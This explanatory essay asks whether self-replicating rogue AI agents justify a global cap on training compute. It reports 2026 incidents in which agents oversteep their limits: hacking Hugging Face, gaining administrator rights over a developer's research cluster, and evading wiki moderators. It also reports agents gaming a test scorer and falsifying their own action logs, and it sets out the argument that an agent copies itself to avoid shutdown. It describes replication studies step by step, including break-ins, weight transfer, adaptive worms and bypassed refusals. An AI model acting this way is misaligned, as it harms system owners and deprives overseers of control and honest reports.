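# Whether self-replicating rogue AI agents are dangerous enough to justify a global cap on training compute

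## The agents, the cap and the question

A self-replicating AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that can set up a working copy of itself on another machine without human help. A global cap on training compute would be an international agreement limiting how much computation anyone may use to train a single AI model. Whether the danger from such agents could justify such a cap depends on engineering, economics, policing, and what a cap could restrict.

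John von Neumann raised the idea of a machine that copies itself in the late 1940s, as Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) recall in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. Computers were then too primitive for this to be a worry, but AI systems have now done it in the laboratory. Pan and colleagues found that 11 of the 32 systems they tested could copy themselves. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, report that the best freely downloadable model copied itself onto a deliberately weak test machine in a third of the attempts it did not refuse. The cap is still only a proposal, and President Trump rejected even a slowdown of frontier AI development in September 2026, according to Hsiao (2026), in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*.

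### What an agent consists of

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another along connections of varying strength. These strengths are the model's weights. During training, a computer runs the network on an enormous number of examples and adjusts the weights wherever the output is poor. The first and largest stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Training produces a file containing the final weights, and anyone with the file and a powerful enough computer can run the model. Running a finished model is called inference.

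A model alone only turns text into more text. To act on the world, it needs a harness (often called "scaffolding"), which is software that lets it run commands and keep working. The harness gives the model a goal, the model writes a command, and the harness runs the command and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This repeats until the task is finished or something breaks. An AI agent is a model combined with a harness and tools so that it can carry out a task over many steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes in its definition that an agent works with little or no human oversight.

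How easily an agent can be stopped depends heavily on where its model's weights are kept. Many companies keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access over the internet. An agent built on such a model must send every request to the company, which can stop answering. Pan and colleagues mainly tested downloadable models for this reason. If OpenAI switched off the server behind one of its models, an agent that relied on it would stop, and so would all its copies. An agent that holds its own weights can't be stopped this way. In the experiments by Air and colleagues, each copy carried the full weights and ran them on its host machine, so it needed nothing from the original after the transfer. It still needed a machine and electricity, which outside a laboratory someone would have to pay for or negligently provide.

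An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Its developer cannot recall it, as Bengio and colleagues point out, and users can remove its safeguards more easily than those of a model behind a company's server. Pan and colleagues saw models with 14 billion parameters (roughly, weights) successfully copy themselves, and a personal computer can run a model of that size. The developer of a closed model could also lose control of it if someone stole its weights or the model itself managed to send them out.

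A rogue agent is an agent that acts outside the control of any person or organisation responsible for it. It may have rebelled, or someone may have released it on purpose and then lost control of it or never meant to keep control. A rogue population consists of many running copies of rogue agents that sustain themselves. People fear such a population much more than any single rogue agent.

### Where the idea of ARA came from

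The standard term for the relevant abilities is autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA. It comes from ARC Evals, now called METR, which set out to test language models for dangerous abilities early enough for a warning to be useful. The group's first public report, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), counts a system as capable of ARA to the extent that it can do four things by itself: make money through freelance work or crime; use money or other resources to get more computing power; install its own weights and harness on new systems and improve them; and notice when a strategy is failing and try another.

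One reason Kinniment and colleagues give for singling out these abilities is that they make it harder to estimate the worst a model could do. A developer can normally assume some limit on how long a model will run and how many copies there will be, but that assumption fails once a system can multiply outside human control. The developer then has to consider what it might achieve with years of running time and thousands or millions of copies, some of which might be earning money, refining their own weights or training a more capable successor. Even crude harms such as blackmail could become serious at that scale. The argument doesn't establish how likely any of this is, and researchers still dispute whether ARA would be a catastrophe in itself or mainly a sign of other dangers.

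Under this definition, an agent can qualify as fully capable of ARA without being able to escape from its developer. Kinniment and colleagues left escape out because they wanted a threshold that would still be meaningful if the weights were stolen or leaked.

The researchers built four agents from then-current versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and gave them 12 tasks, ranging from finding a password in a file system to retraining a small open-weight model to handle longer texts. The tasks were meant to be easier than ARA, so failing most of them was good evidence that an agent was far from ARA, but passing all of them would not have shown that the agent was capable of it. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. That result is now of historical interest, but the same asymmetry applies to any test made of separate, simplified steps.

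### Copying, surviving and adapting

The word "self-replication" covers achievements of very different difficulty. The narrowest is copying, which Pan and colleagues define as creating, without human help, a separate running copy with the same functions on a device to which the system has access. An agent can pass that test even if the copy lasts only a few hours, because the definition doesn't require the copy to earn enough to cover its running costs or to withstand attempts to remove it.

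Surviving means that the copies keep running even though computing costs money and people will try to shut them down. Two of the four abilities in the 2023 definition concern money and computing power, but none is the ability to hide or resist shutdown. METR addressed this in 2024 in its work on what it called rogue replication. According to Air and colleagues, that work treats agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat.

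Two quantities make survival easier to discuss. The loss rate is the share of running copies shut down per day. The reproduction number, a term from the study of epidemics, is the average number of new copies that one copy makes before its own shutdown. If both the pace of copying and the loss rate hold steady, then

reproduction number = new copies per running copy per day ÷ loss rate.

As an invented example, suppose each copy makes a new one every ten days. If 5% of copies are lost each day, a copy lasts 20 days on average and leaves two successors, so the population grows. If 20% are lost each day, a copy lasts five days on average and leaves half a successor, so the population dies out, however good the agents are at copying themselves. The population grows only if the reproduction number, the average number of successors each copy leaves, is above one. A laboratory success rate does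 not settle whether it is, because agents in a laboratory face no defenders and have no bills to pay.

Under the ARA definition, an agent adapts when it finds a way round an obstacle, which it may do without changing its weights. Agents can also adapt in a deeper sense, if the copies themselves change from one generation to the next. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that a language model, unlike any organism, can copy itself without mutation, whereas a lineage whose copies inherit small variations can evolve. Its experiments show inherited variation, but in small models, and the one real large language model among them could not pass on its full competence within the computing budget. Exact copying is easier for a present-day agent, but it gives every copy the same weaknesses.

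For all three, capability (whether a model can do something if it tries) is distinct from propensity (whether it tries). Most of the tests measure capability. Kinniment and colleagues even overwrote their models' refusals, changing a statement that the model could not do the task into one that it would make a plan, because they wanted to measure ability rather than inclination. A high score on such a test is no evidence that the model would copy itself unasked. But a model's reluctance is little reassurance if a person can instruct or retrain it to be willing. Bengio and colleagues add that any loss of control also requires an environment that gives the system the access and the opportunity.

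### What a cap on training compute would limit

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second. At full speed, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would take one H100 about 32 years, or a thousand of them about 12 days. Researchers have proposed caps between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, according to the comparison of eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026).

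Advocates want to cap training compute because models have generally become more capable as developers used more computation to train them, and because governments could check how much is used. AI chips are expensive and specialised, and a leading model needs thousands of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives this reasoning and includes a full draft treaty, to be led by the United States and China. The draft defines training as any process that adjusts a model's weights, including later refinement of a finished model, which has a separate, lower limit. Writing a better prompt or harness doesn't change the weights, so it wouldn't count towards either limit.

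A cap therefore limits how people make models, not how they run finished ones. Copying a file of weights involves no training, so a rogue population could grow from ten copies to a million without doing anything that counts towards the cap. Its members would do something the cap forbids, even in principle, only if they began to retrain themselves. A cap can act on rogue agents only by preventing the creation of the models they would have run on.

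Scher and colleagues acknowledge this. Their agreement would leave present AI systems in use. They argue for acting before anyone trains a dangerous model because governments would afterwards have to control inference as well, which would take more invasive measures. They also propose other controls alongside the cap, including chip tracking and restrictions on research. Some of these might directly hinder a population of rogue agents, but they are additions to the cap and have their own drawbacks.

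### The case for a cap as a chain of claims

With these terms in hand, the argument from self-replicating agents to a global cap comes to six claims:

1. AI agents can replicate in the real world.
2. Some of them will get loose.
3. The loose agents will grow into a rogue population that persists.
4. The result will be catastrophic.
5. A cap on training compute would prevent it.
6. Nothing cheaper would do as well.

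The argument depends on all of them. If agents replicate well but shutdowns keep the reproduction number below one, each outbreak dies out, and the world has a familiar security problem. If a population persists but lives off petty fraud, as ordinary criminal software does, it would be a lasting nuisance and expense, but hardly a reason to halt the development of a technology everywhere. If capable agents never get out of human control, the results seen in the laboratory don't occur outside it.

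A person could also accept that rogue agents are as dangerous as claimed and still reject a cap. A cap would not stop agents that run on existing models or on models small enough to fall below the limit. And if better protection of weights, checks by firms that rent out computers and an organised hunt for rogue copies would remove most of the risk, a cap would be a very expensive way to remove the rest. Each demonstration that a small, downloadable model can copy itself strengthens the claim that agents can replicate, but weakens the claim that a cap would help, because that model has already been trained.

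None of this requires certainty. Governments insure against unlikely disasters, and a weak link lowers the value of the cap without necessarily destroying it. Roughly, the benefit of the cap as an answer to rogue agents is

P × E × H,

where P is the probability that the first four claims all come true in the absence of a cap, E is the share of the remaining risk that a cap would remove after cheaper measures had done their work, and H is the size of the harm. P is itself a product. If each of the four claims has a probability of 80%, given the ones before it, P is about 41%; if just one of them drops to 5%, P falls below 3%. A large enough H can make up for a small P. It cannot make up for an E of zero, and a cap that does not touch the relevant models has an E of zero however terrible the catastrophe would be.

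A cap could still be a good idea if the chain breaks, because there are other arguments for one. Scher and colleagues base theirs mainly on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task. They think it is likely to end in human extinction if it comes before anyone knows how to make it safe, and that even a 10% chance of that outcome would be reason enough to stop. They add that a halt would also help against mass unemployment, instability between states and the misuse of powerful AI. Someone persuaded by these reasons can support a cap whether or not rogue replication is a serious risk. The harder question is whether self-replicating agents would justify a cap if the other reasons failed.

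## How AI agents copy themselves in tests

The argument for a cap begins with the claim that AI agents can replicate in the real world. Most of the evidence for this claim comes from laboratories, where researchers choose which steps of replication to leave to the agent.

Self-replication has five stages. First, the agent has to reach another computer over a network. Second, it has to gain the right to run programs there, either with a login that someone gave it or by breaking in. Third, it has to transfer its weights and harness, or download the weights from a public website. Fourth, it has to start the copy, which can be difficult because it means installing the supporting software and getting a file of many gigabytes to run on unfamiliar hardware. Fifth, for replication to continue, the copy has to be able to repeat the process on another machine.

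### Copying to an open machine

Pan and colleagues tested whether AI agents could move a copy of themselves to another device and start it. They simulated the device on a physical server in their laboratory and gave the agent access, so it didn't have to break in. The device had only basic software, and the agent had to find out what was missing and install it. The researchers told the agent to replicate but gave it no list of steps. Each system got ten attempts, and an attempt succeeded only if the copied model and the copied harness were both running and answering requests at the end.

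One of the 11 successful systems, a model with 14 billion parameters, succeeded in only one of its ten attempts, while a model with 123 billion succeeded in 70%. The only models that succeeded averaged above 39 on LiveBench, a public test of general abilities such as reasoning and language. Nobody had trained these models to copy themselves, and the harness had no special features for the purpose, so the skill seems to have come with ordinary competence at running a computer. The agents often got around obstacles, for instance by stopping another program that was in the way, and some succeeded even on devices with too little disk space or a restricted network connection.

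An earlier paper by the same group, from Fudan University in Shanghai, reported that two models of about 70 billion parameters copied themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. According to a review on the forum LessWrong, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, the models did copy themselves, but the result fell short of METR's threshold for ARA. The later paper seems to fall short too, because its agents were given a machine and so did not show that they could acquire one.

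These results seemed odd at the time because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had recently reported that much stronger models could do only a few of the sub-tasks involved in replication. Pan and colleagues suggest the difference came from the harness, the software around the model, which the companies had not described in enough detail for anyone to repeat their tests. Pan and colleagues' harness made the model state what it had learned, what was still lacking and what its next three steps would be before it acted. If that explains the difference, a low score may reflect the harness as much as the model.

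The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, instead scored the parts of the job separately. Its *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) has 86 tasks in 20 families, covering four areas: obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out of its developer's systems, setting up copies on new machines, and staying on those machines for long periods. With ten tries at each task, the best performer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed more than half the time on 15 of the 20 families.

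An agent that completes a task only 7% of the time has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, if the tries are independent. Allowing ten tries is too generous unless the agent could fail nine times without setting off an alarm.

The scores were also uneven. Models did well at obtaining computing power, for example by navigating the websites of firms that rent it out, but badly at setting up copies and keeping access to them. As with the 2023 tests, passing every part would not prove that an agent could do the whole task, and the AI Security Institute does not claim that it would. An agent that completes each of five stages 80% of the time gets through all five only about a third of the time. Black and colleagues concluded that the models of early 2025 posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving fast. Air and colleagues later reported that the institute's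 measure of replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The component skills improved steeply, but a score of 60% does not mean a 60% chance of replicating.

### Breaking in first

Air and colleagues, at the research group Palisade, tested breaking in and copying together. They started an agent on one machine, told it to get into a particular second machine and set up a working copy of a model there, and gave it no further help. The second machine ran a web application with one easily exploited security flaw and had no defenses. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests.

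The table gives the results against the same first target. The researchers leave out runs in which the model refused the task. The last column counts those runs as failures, so its figures are lower than the ones they quote.

| Model | Weights it copied | Runs | Refusals | Successes | Success rate without refusals | Success rate over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
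| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

Only the Qwen models, open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, replicated themselves here. Claude and GPT had no access to their own weights, so the researchers gave them Qwen's to copy. When Opus 4.6 succeeded, it left behind a working Qwen, a much weaker model. The 81% therefore measures skill at breaking in and installing a model, and Air and colleagues use it as a guide to what open-weight models might do once they catch up.

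Leaving out the refusals makes sense for measuring capability, especially since they were inconsistent. But they matter for understanding what the released models did when asked, and GPT-5.4 refused more than half the requests. The samples are also small. Sixteen successes in 48 attempts is compatible with a true success rate from about a fifth to nearly a half, so the apparent tie between Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 is weak evidence that they are equally capable.

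Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes an outside expert, Casanova-Mazet, who sees the rise in success rate from 6% to 81% within 12 months as the really new part of the study. Almost all of that gain, from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, came from moving and starting a large model, which engineers do every day for legitimate reasons. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but it transferred the weights in only eight and got a copy to respond in two. Opus 4.5 also broke in every time and transferred the weights in 32 of 37 runs, but got a copy to respond in just six. Opus 4.6 broke into the target in 35 of 36 runs and got a copy to respond in 29. The targets were too easy to separate the three Claude models, so the trend doesn't show whether they became better at breaking in.

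Qwen3.6-27B had more trouble taking control, which it did in 28 of the 48 runs where it accepted the task. It transferred the weights in 27 of those 28 runs and ended with a responding copy in 16.

The experiment also reached the last stage, in which the copy repeats the process. The researchers saved the machine that a successful agent had set up, started the copy on it, and gave it a new target with a different flaw. The copies of Qwen3.5-122B broke into their targets more reliably than the original had, in 94% of accepted runs on the second target and 96% on the third, compared with 64% on the first. But they were worse at copying themselves, and the overall success rate fell from 19% to 9% and then to 6%. Air and colleagues attribute most failures after the break-in to transfers that timed out and agents that reached the limit on how much text they can process at once, rather than to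 a lack of ability. Better harnesses might fix both problems.

In one demonstration, researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada with one instruction and let it run. It broke into a machine in the United States and installed itself there. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the next copy to one in India. The chain covered four machines in 2 hours and 41 minutes before the researchers stopped it, with the last copy ready to continue. One completed run doesn't establish a success rate. If each step had succeeded independently a third of the time, only one chain in 27 would have got that far. The researchers had also arranged for each machine to find the next one under the same name, so the agents never had to search for a target.

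### Spreading through a network

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human help. Ordinary worms exploit a fixed list of security flaws, so defenders can stop them by repairing those flaws. The WannaCry worm disrupted hundreds of thousands of computers within days in 2017, although a repair for the flaw it used had existed for months. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent could get around such repairs by working out a new attack for each machine. The group, based mainly at the University of Toronto, built such a worm and released it into a sealed virtual network.

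The network had 33 machines, including servers, office computers and small connected devices, and each had at least one known weakness of a kind common in company networks. The worm started with no information about the machines or their weaknesses. The researchers ran the experiment 15 times for seven days each. On average, the worm gained administrator rights on 23 machines and installed itself on 20, or 62% of the network. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations.

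The worm ran on an unmodified open-weight model from 2025, small enough for a single AI chip. On its own, the model was bad at breaking into machines. It tended to repeat attacks that had already failed and lose track of what it had found. The harness made up for much of this by breaking the work into stages, keeping notes, supplying relevant facts and making the model drop ideas that weren't working. It also let the worm read public notices about newly discovered flaws, and the worm used three flaws that became known only after the model's training had ended. The agents still failed often, but the copies shared what they learned and kept returning to difficult machines until one of them got in.

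Most small devices can't run a language model, so in this experiment a copy on such a device sent its questions to a model on a larger infected machine. At the start, the model ran on computers outside the network, which the researchers supplied to represent machines captured in earlier break-ins. As the worm captured machines with suitable chips, it ran the model on those instead. An individual copy could therefore be unable to work alone, but the worm as a whole didn't depend on any single machine. Pan and colleagues require a copy to have the full functions of the original, so many of the 20 would hardly count under their definition.

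Guan and colleagues report that the worm took about five days to reach half the network, because each target needed hundreds of calls to the model. Reaching half the network meant growing from one machine to 16, which is four doublings, so the average doubling time was roughly 30 hours. That is slow compared with WannaCry, but most organisations take longer than that to patch their software.

The worm spread at this pace on a network where every machine was vulnerable, every machine could reach every other, and no active defence was running. The researchers describe that layout as a worst case and say that even basic divisions between parts of the network would have substantially limited the spread. They did put the worm at a disadvantage by giving it no means of hiding and no instruction to try. It still sometimes rewrote its own code to get past security controls on the machine it was using,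 so the team kept the real barriers outside the virtual machines.

### Cheap home devices

So far the copies have depended on machines with expensive AI chips, which are fairly scarce and usually monitored by their owners. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) examines whether a population of copies could survive on household electronics instead. Zhou and Freeman work at Anthropic, and their study consists of separate experiments that are easy to conflate.

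One test involved starting a copy on unfamiliar hardware. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware, which ranged from a small hobbyist board to a gaming computer. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reports in *Claude团队又搞事* (2026) that the first model, Qwen3.5-9B, installed Meta's similarly sized Llama 3.1 8B rather than itself. The finding is useful even without self-copying, because ordinary malicious software adapts badly to unfamiliar machines.

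In another experiment, researchers tested whether the cheapest devices could run a capable model. They bought 15 off-brand television boxes for about $55 each and divided a model with 26 billion parameters among them, since no single box had enough memory to hold it. People installed the model in this test. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) per second, so a reply of 500 tokens would take about 21 minutes. If breaking into a new device takes a few hundred such replies, as it did in the Toronto network, a copy would need several days to make each new copy. Zhou and Freeman likewise expect a population of this kind to double over days.

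A third experiment tested replication from start to finish on eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices behind a firewall. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had to find the machines, copy a model to each and set it up. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to do them in sequence.

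Even here, GLM-5.2 spread a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, rather than copying itself. GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server throughout because the imitation devices were too small for it (The Dispute Index, *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics*, 2026). Switching off that server would have stopped the spread. The agent also didn't have to break into the devices, because they had an open connection that required no password. Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound on success in the real world and write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, 2026).

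Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, was harsher. In *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, Nolan (2026) reports a post in which Kurtzer objected that Anthropic's own test software had launched the agents, that the agents had orders to spread, and that the success was engineered by omitting a password. The objection about orders fails because the study tested whether agents could spread, not whether they tend to. The missing password is a serious limitation because it removed one of the hardest stages. If anything, there is a better reason than Kurtzer's to deny that the study showed self-replication, which is that the model that spread was separate from the model that did the thinking.

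Zhou and Freeman's warning depends on a forecast that, if small models keep improving at their past rate, one of them should match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026. The same model could then both do the thinking and spread. They call the date a rough estimate. A model can fit on a device long before it is useful there. When Saxton put a one-billion-parameter model on the cheap computer that controls the lights at home, it output a message that it had switched on a light in the garage, which has no light.

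When small models left notes for later copies, the success rate at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones, even though the weights stayed the same. A population of identical models can therefore accumulate experience, which somewhat weakens the hope that exact copies will keep making the same mistakes.

### From prepared targets to the open internet

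The researchers in all these studies prepared the targets, and nobody was defending them. How much this matters differs from stage to stage.

Of the tests' limitations, the weakness of their targets is becoming less important most quickly. Air and colleagues and Guan and colleagues planted kinds of flaws that are common in real networks. Air and colleagues concede that their web applications made the task unusually easy, since each one stored a login to the whole machine, which real applications rarely do. An agent outside the laboratory would generally need further steps, but open-weight models have become much better at such work since those tests. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, the successor to the model in the Android experiment, can build complete and sophisticated attacks without human help, and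 that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. This evidence concerns breaking in rather than replication, but breaking in was the hardest stage for Qwen3.6-27B. It would therefore be rash to assume that today's open-weight models need targets as weak as those of May 2026.

Air and colleagues gave their agents the name of the machine to attack and did not test searching for targets at scale. They think the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with suitable chips. The Toronto worm and GLM-5.2 did search for machines, but in small closed networks where everything they found was vulnerable. If, hypothetically, one machine in a thousand were suitable and an agent needed an hour to examine each, it would spend about six weeks searching and, at the speeds Air and colleagues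 recorded, less than an hour copying itself. If a quick scan could rule out all but ten candidates, the search would take less than a day. The pace of replication outside the laboratory therefore depends heavily on how quickly agents can find suitable machines there, which these experiments did not measure.

Hardware limits the choice of targets further. Qwen3.6-27B, the best self-replicator in the Palisade tests, ran on a single AI chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and only a small share of the servers on the internet have comparable hardware. Home devices are far more numerous and often badly protected, but they have little computing power. Zhou and Freeman estimated what a very large number of them could do together, using the example of Kimwolf, a criminal network of hijacked devices that at its peak included more than two million, mostly television boxes and cheap routers. In groups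 of 15, these devices could run about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model at once. According to 量子位, their combined output would equal that of about 40 H100 chips, less than a thousandth of what the largest AI companies use to train a single model.

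## How rogue agents could come to be at large

In the replication tests, a researcher started every agent and could switch it off. The second claim in the chain is that some agents will get loose and run where nobody responsible for them can stop them. A person could release a replicating agent on purpose, a developer's agent could get out while pursuing an ordinary task, or a model could copy itself out to keep existing. Deliberate release requires only that the model be able to replicate, but a model that flees to save itself must also be inclined to do so.

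### Release by a person

Someone who wants to release a self-replicating rogue agent needs a capable model, a machine for the first copy, and a way around the model's refusals. The refusals of open-weight models are a weak obstacle. Air and colleagues tried 22 wordings of their request. The largest Qwen model they tested refused more than half the time, but two smaller ones, with 35 billion parameters each, refused only once in 57 runs combined. The newer of the two produced a working copy of itself in 4 of 31 attempts.

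Most people with a use for such an agent would want to stay in charge of it. Criminals already use self-spreading software routinely, but a criminal who can't direct a worm can't easily profit from it. A criminal's agents would become a rogue population only if their owner lost control of them, for example if the police arrested the owner and the copies kept running. Vandals and careless experimenters might not care about keeping control.

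Nobody has measured how many people would release a rogue agent, but one would be enough. Suppose that 100,000 people have the weights and the necessary skill, and that each has a one in 100,000 chance of releasing an agent. The chance that at least one of them does is about 63%. The number of people with the means is also likely to grow. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that many other models, including open ones, will soon match the hacking ability of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

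### Getting out during a task

A company's agent usually works in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that carries out the commands the model writes. The model runs on other machines, so an agent that escapes its sandbox still depends on a server the developer can switch off. To become independent, it would have to move its weights to hardware outside the developer's control and run them there.

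Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on dangerous technologies, describes one way a rogue agent could come to be at large in ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026). The agent arranges to run on a cloud company's machines, and either pays for them itself or goes unnoticed by whoever is paying.

The researcher Oliver Sourbut distinguishes between breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. An agent breaks in when it enters someone else's system, and breaks out when it gets past the barriers of its sandbox. After a full escape, it runs where its developer can't reach it. In an insider infiltration, it stays on the developer's machines and gains power there. An agent can break in and out many times without getting closer to a full escape.

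### The incidents of 2026

On 24 May 2026, according to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison, AI agents began posting links on DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents, which were OpenAI's, used the site as a message board to work together on their tasks. A moderator cleaned up the pages on 2 June, but in the week after 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits. When they noticed that someone was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names beginning with ZZZ. They also imitated the administrator's user name by replacing one letter with a Cyrillic lookalike. The edits stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July.

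Independent researchers found the agents' activity on the wiki in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised behaviour by AI agents, Reuters reported. OpenAI acknowledged it on 5 September. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the company admitted that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. Anyone may edit the wiki, so the agents did not have to break into it.

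The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, went much further. In July OpenAI was testing its models, with reduced safeguards, on a collection of 898 hacking exercises called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. The collection included 198 exercises that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Agents stuck on such exercises found that they could use a shared software service to leave one another messages and to reach the internet.

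METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the main message board and over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents specialised in coordination, and one handed out hundreds of assignments.

The agents were trying to pass the test. They had already worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they believed the scoring program would also check whether they had obtained those answers honestly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for honesty, so the operation gained them nothing. While preparing to deceive the scorer, some agents learned to falsify the record of their own actions, and METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it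 examined.

OpenAI reports that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers (programs that process users' data sets), gained full control of at least one server and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and announced the break-in three days later. OpenAI did not link the break-in to its own agents until 20 July, after an alarm about unusual activity in its network, where agents had just gained administrator rights over a research cluster. By 25 July the company had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible.

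Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own, all in hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error connected them to the real internet, so they could break into real systems without first escaping a test environment. In July, Anthropic reported that a review of 141,006 test runs had uncovered the first three incidents, which involved six runs. The models, which TechSpot identifies as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, compromised the systems of three organisations. The fourth incident dated from January, but Anthropic found it only in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*. After that larger scan, Anthropic reported no other cases of similar or worse severity.

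The *Incident Report* (2026) by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. The testers had deliberately switched on internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In ten of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

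In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and pressed the project's maintainer to accept it under several invented identities, but the maintainer refused. Another agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the first alarm. It found no resulting harm, and found that no agent had tried to break out of the sandbox.

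| Incident | Reach beyond the test environment | Copying of weights | Running independently of the developer or tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki, 24 May to 2 July | Edited a public website | None reported | None reported |
| Hugging Face, 8 to 13 July | Ran commands on another company's servers | None reported | None reported; OpenAI shut the models down |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Entered outside systems over an accidental connection | None reported | None reported |
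| AISI's test, 25 to 28 July | Targeted real people and organisations over a permitted connection | None reported | None reported; AISI ended the runs |

In Sourbut's terms, agents broke in repeatedly, and OpenAI's agents also broke out. OpenAI's agents came closest to insider infiltration when they gained administrator rights over the company's research cluster. None of these accounts describes a full escape, although METR's investigators did not examine how far the security breach extended.

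The agents' dependence on their test runs limited the attack on Hugging Face. A large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators METR had identified, stopped at about the same time early on 12 July, and activity fell sharply. METR could not establish why those runs ended. The agents had gained control of other people's machines but had no way to keep themselves running after the test runs ended.

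An operation can outlast the agents that start it, even if no copy of them survives. On 19 July, agents using a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in shared storage, and used them to regain administrator rights. Shutting down the agents behind an attack is therefore not enough if their notes and stolen passwords remain where new agents can find them.

How often agents overstep depends heavily on their circumstances. They did so in 8% of AISI's runs, but in only about one in 23,500 of the runs in Anthropic's first review, most of which had no internet connection to misuse. Of 533 agents that had been on OpenAI's message board for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face, over 90% joined in. OpenAI later found that its public product's standard harness and instructions could reduce agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure in these exercises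 more than a hundredfold. That is reassuring about ordinary use, but the careers organisation 80,000 Hours notes that METR had already catalogued 44 cases of agents knowingly overstepping their instructions inside AI companies.

A full escape is much easier for an agent built on an open-weight model, because it can download its weights from a public website. In some of the Palisade tests, agents told to copy a Qwen model downloaded it from Hugging Face, unprompted, instead of transferring the file they had. A company that runs a capable open-weight agent with poor security could therefore lose control of it without anyone stealing the weights. The incidents of 2026 all involved closed models, so they provide little evidence about how likely such an escape is.

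### Copying out to survive

A model could also leave because it is about to be shut down. The usual argument for expecting this is that an agent shut down halfway through a long-term goal will not achieve it, so avoiding shutdown is useful for almost any such goal, and so is keeping a spare copy. Researchers call these aims instrumentally convergent, because agents with very different final goals would all have reason to adopt them. The argument doesn't assume that the model fears death.

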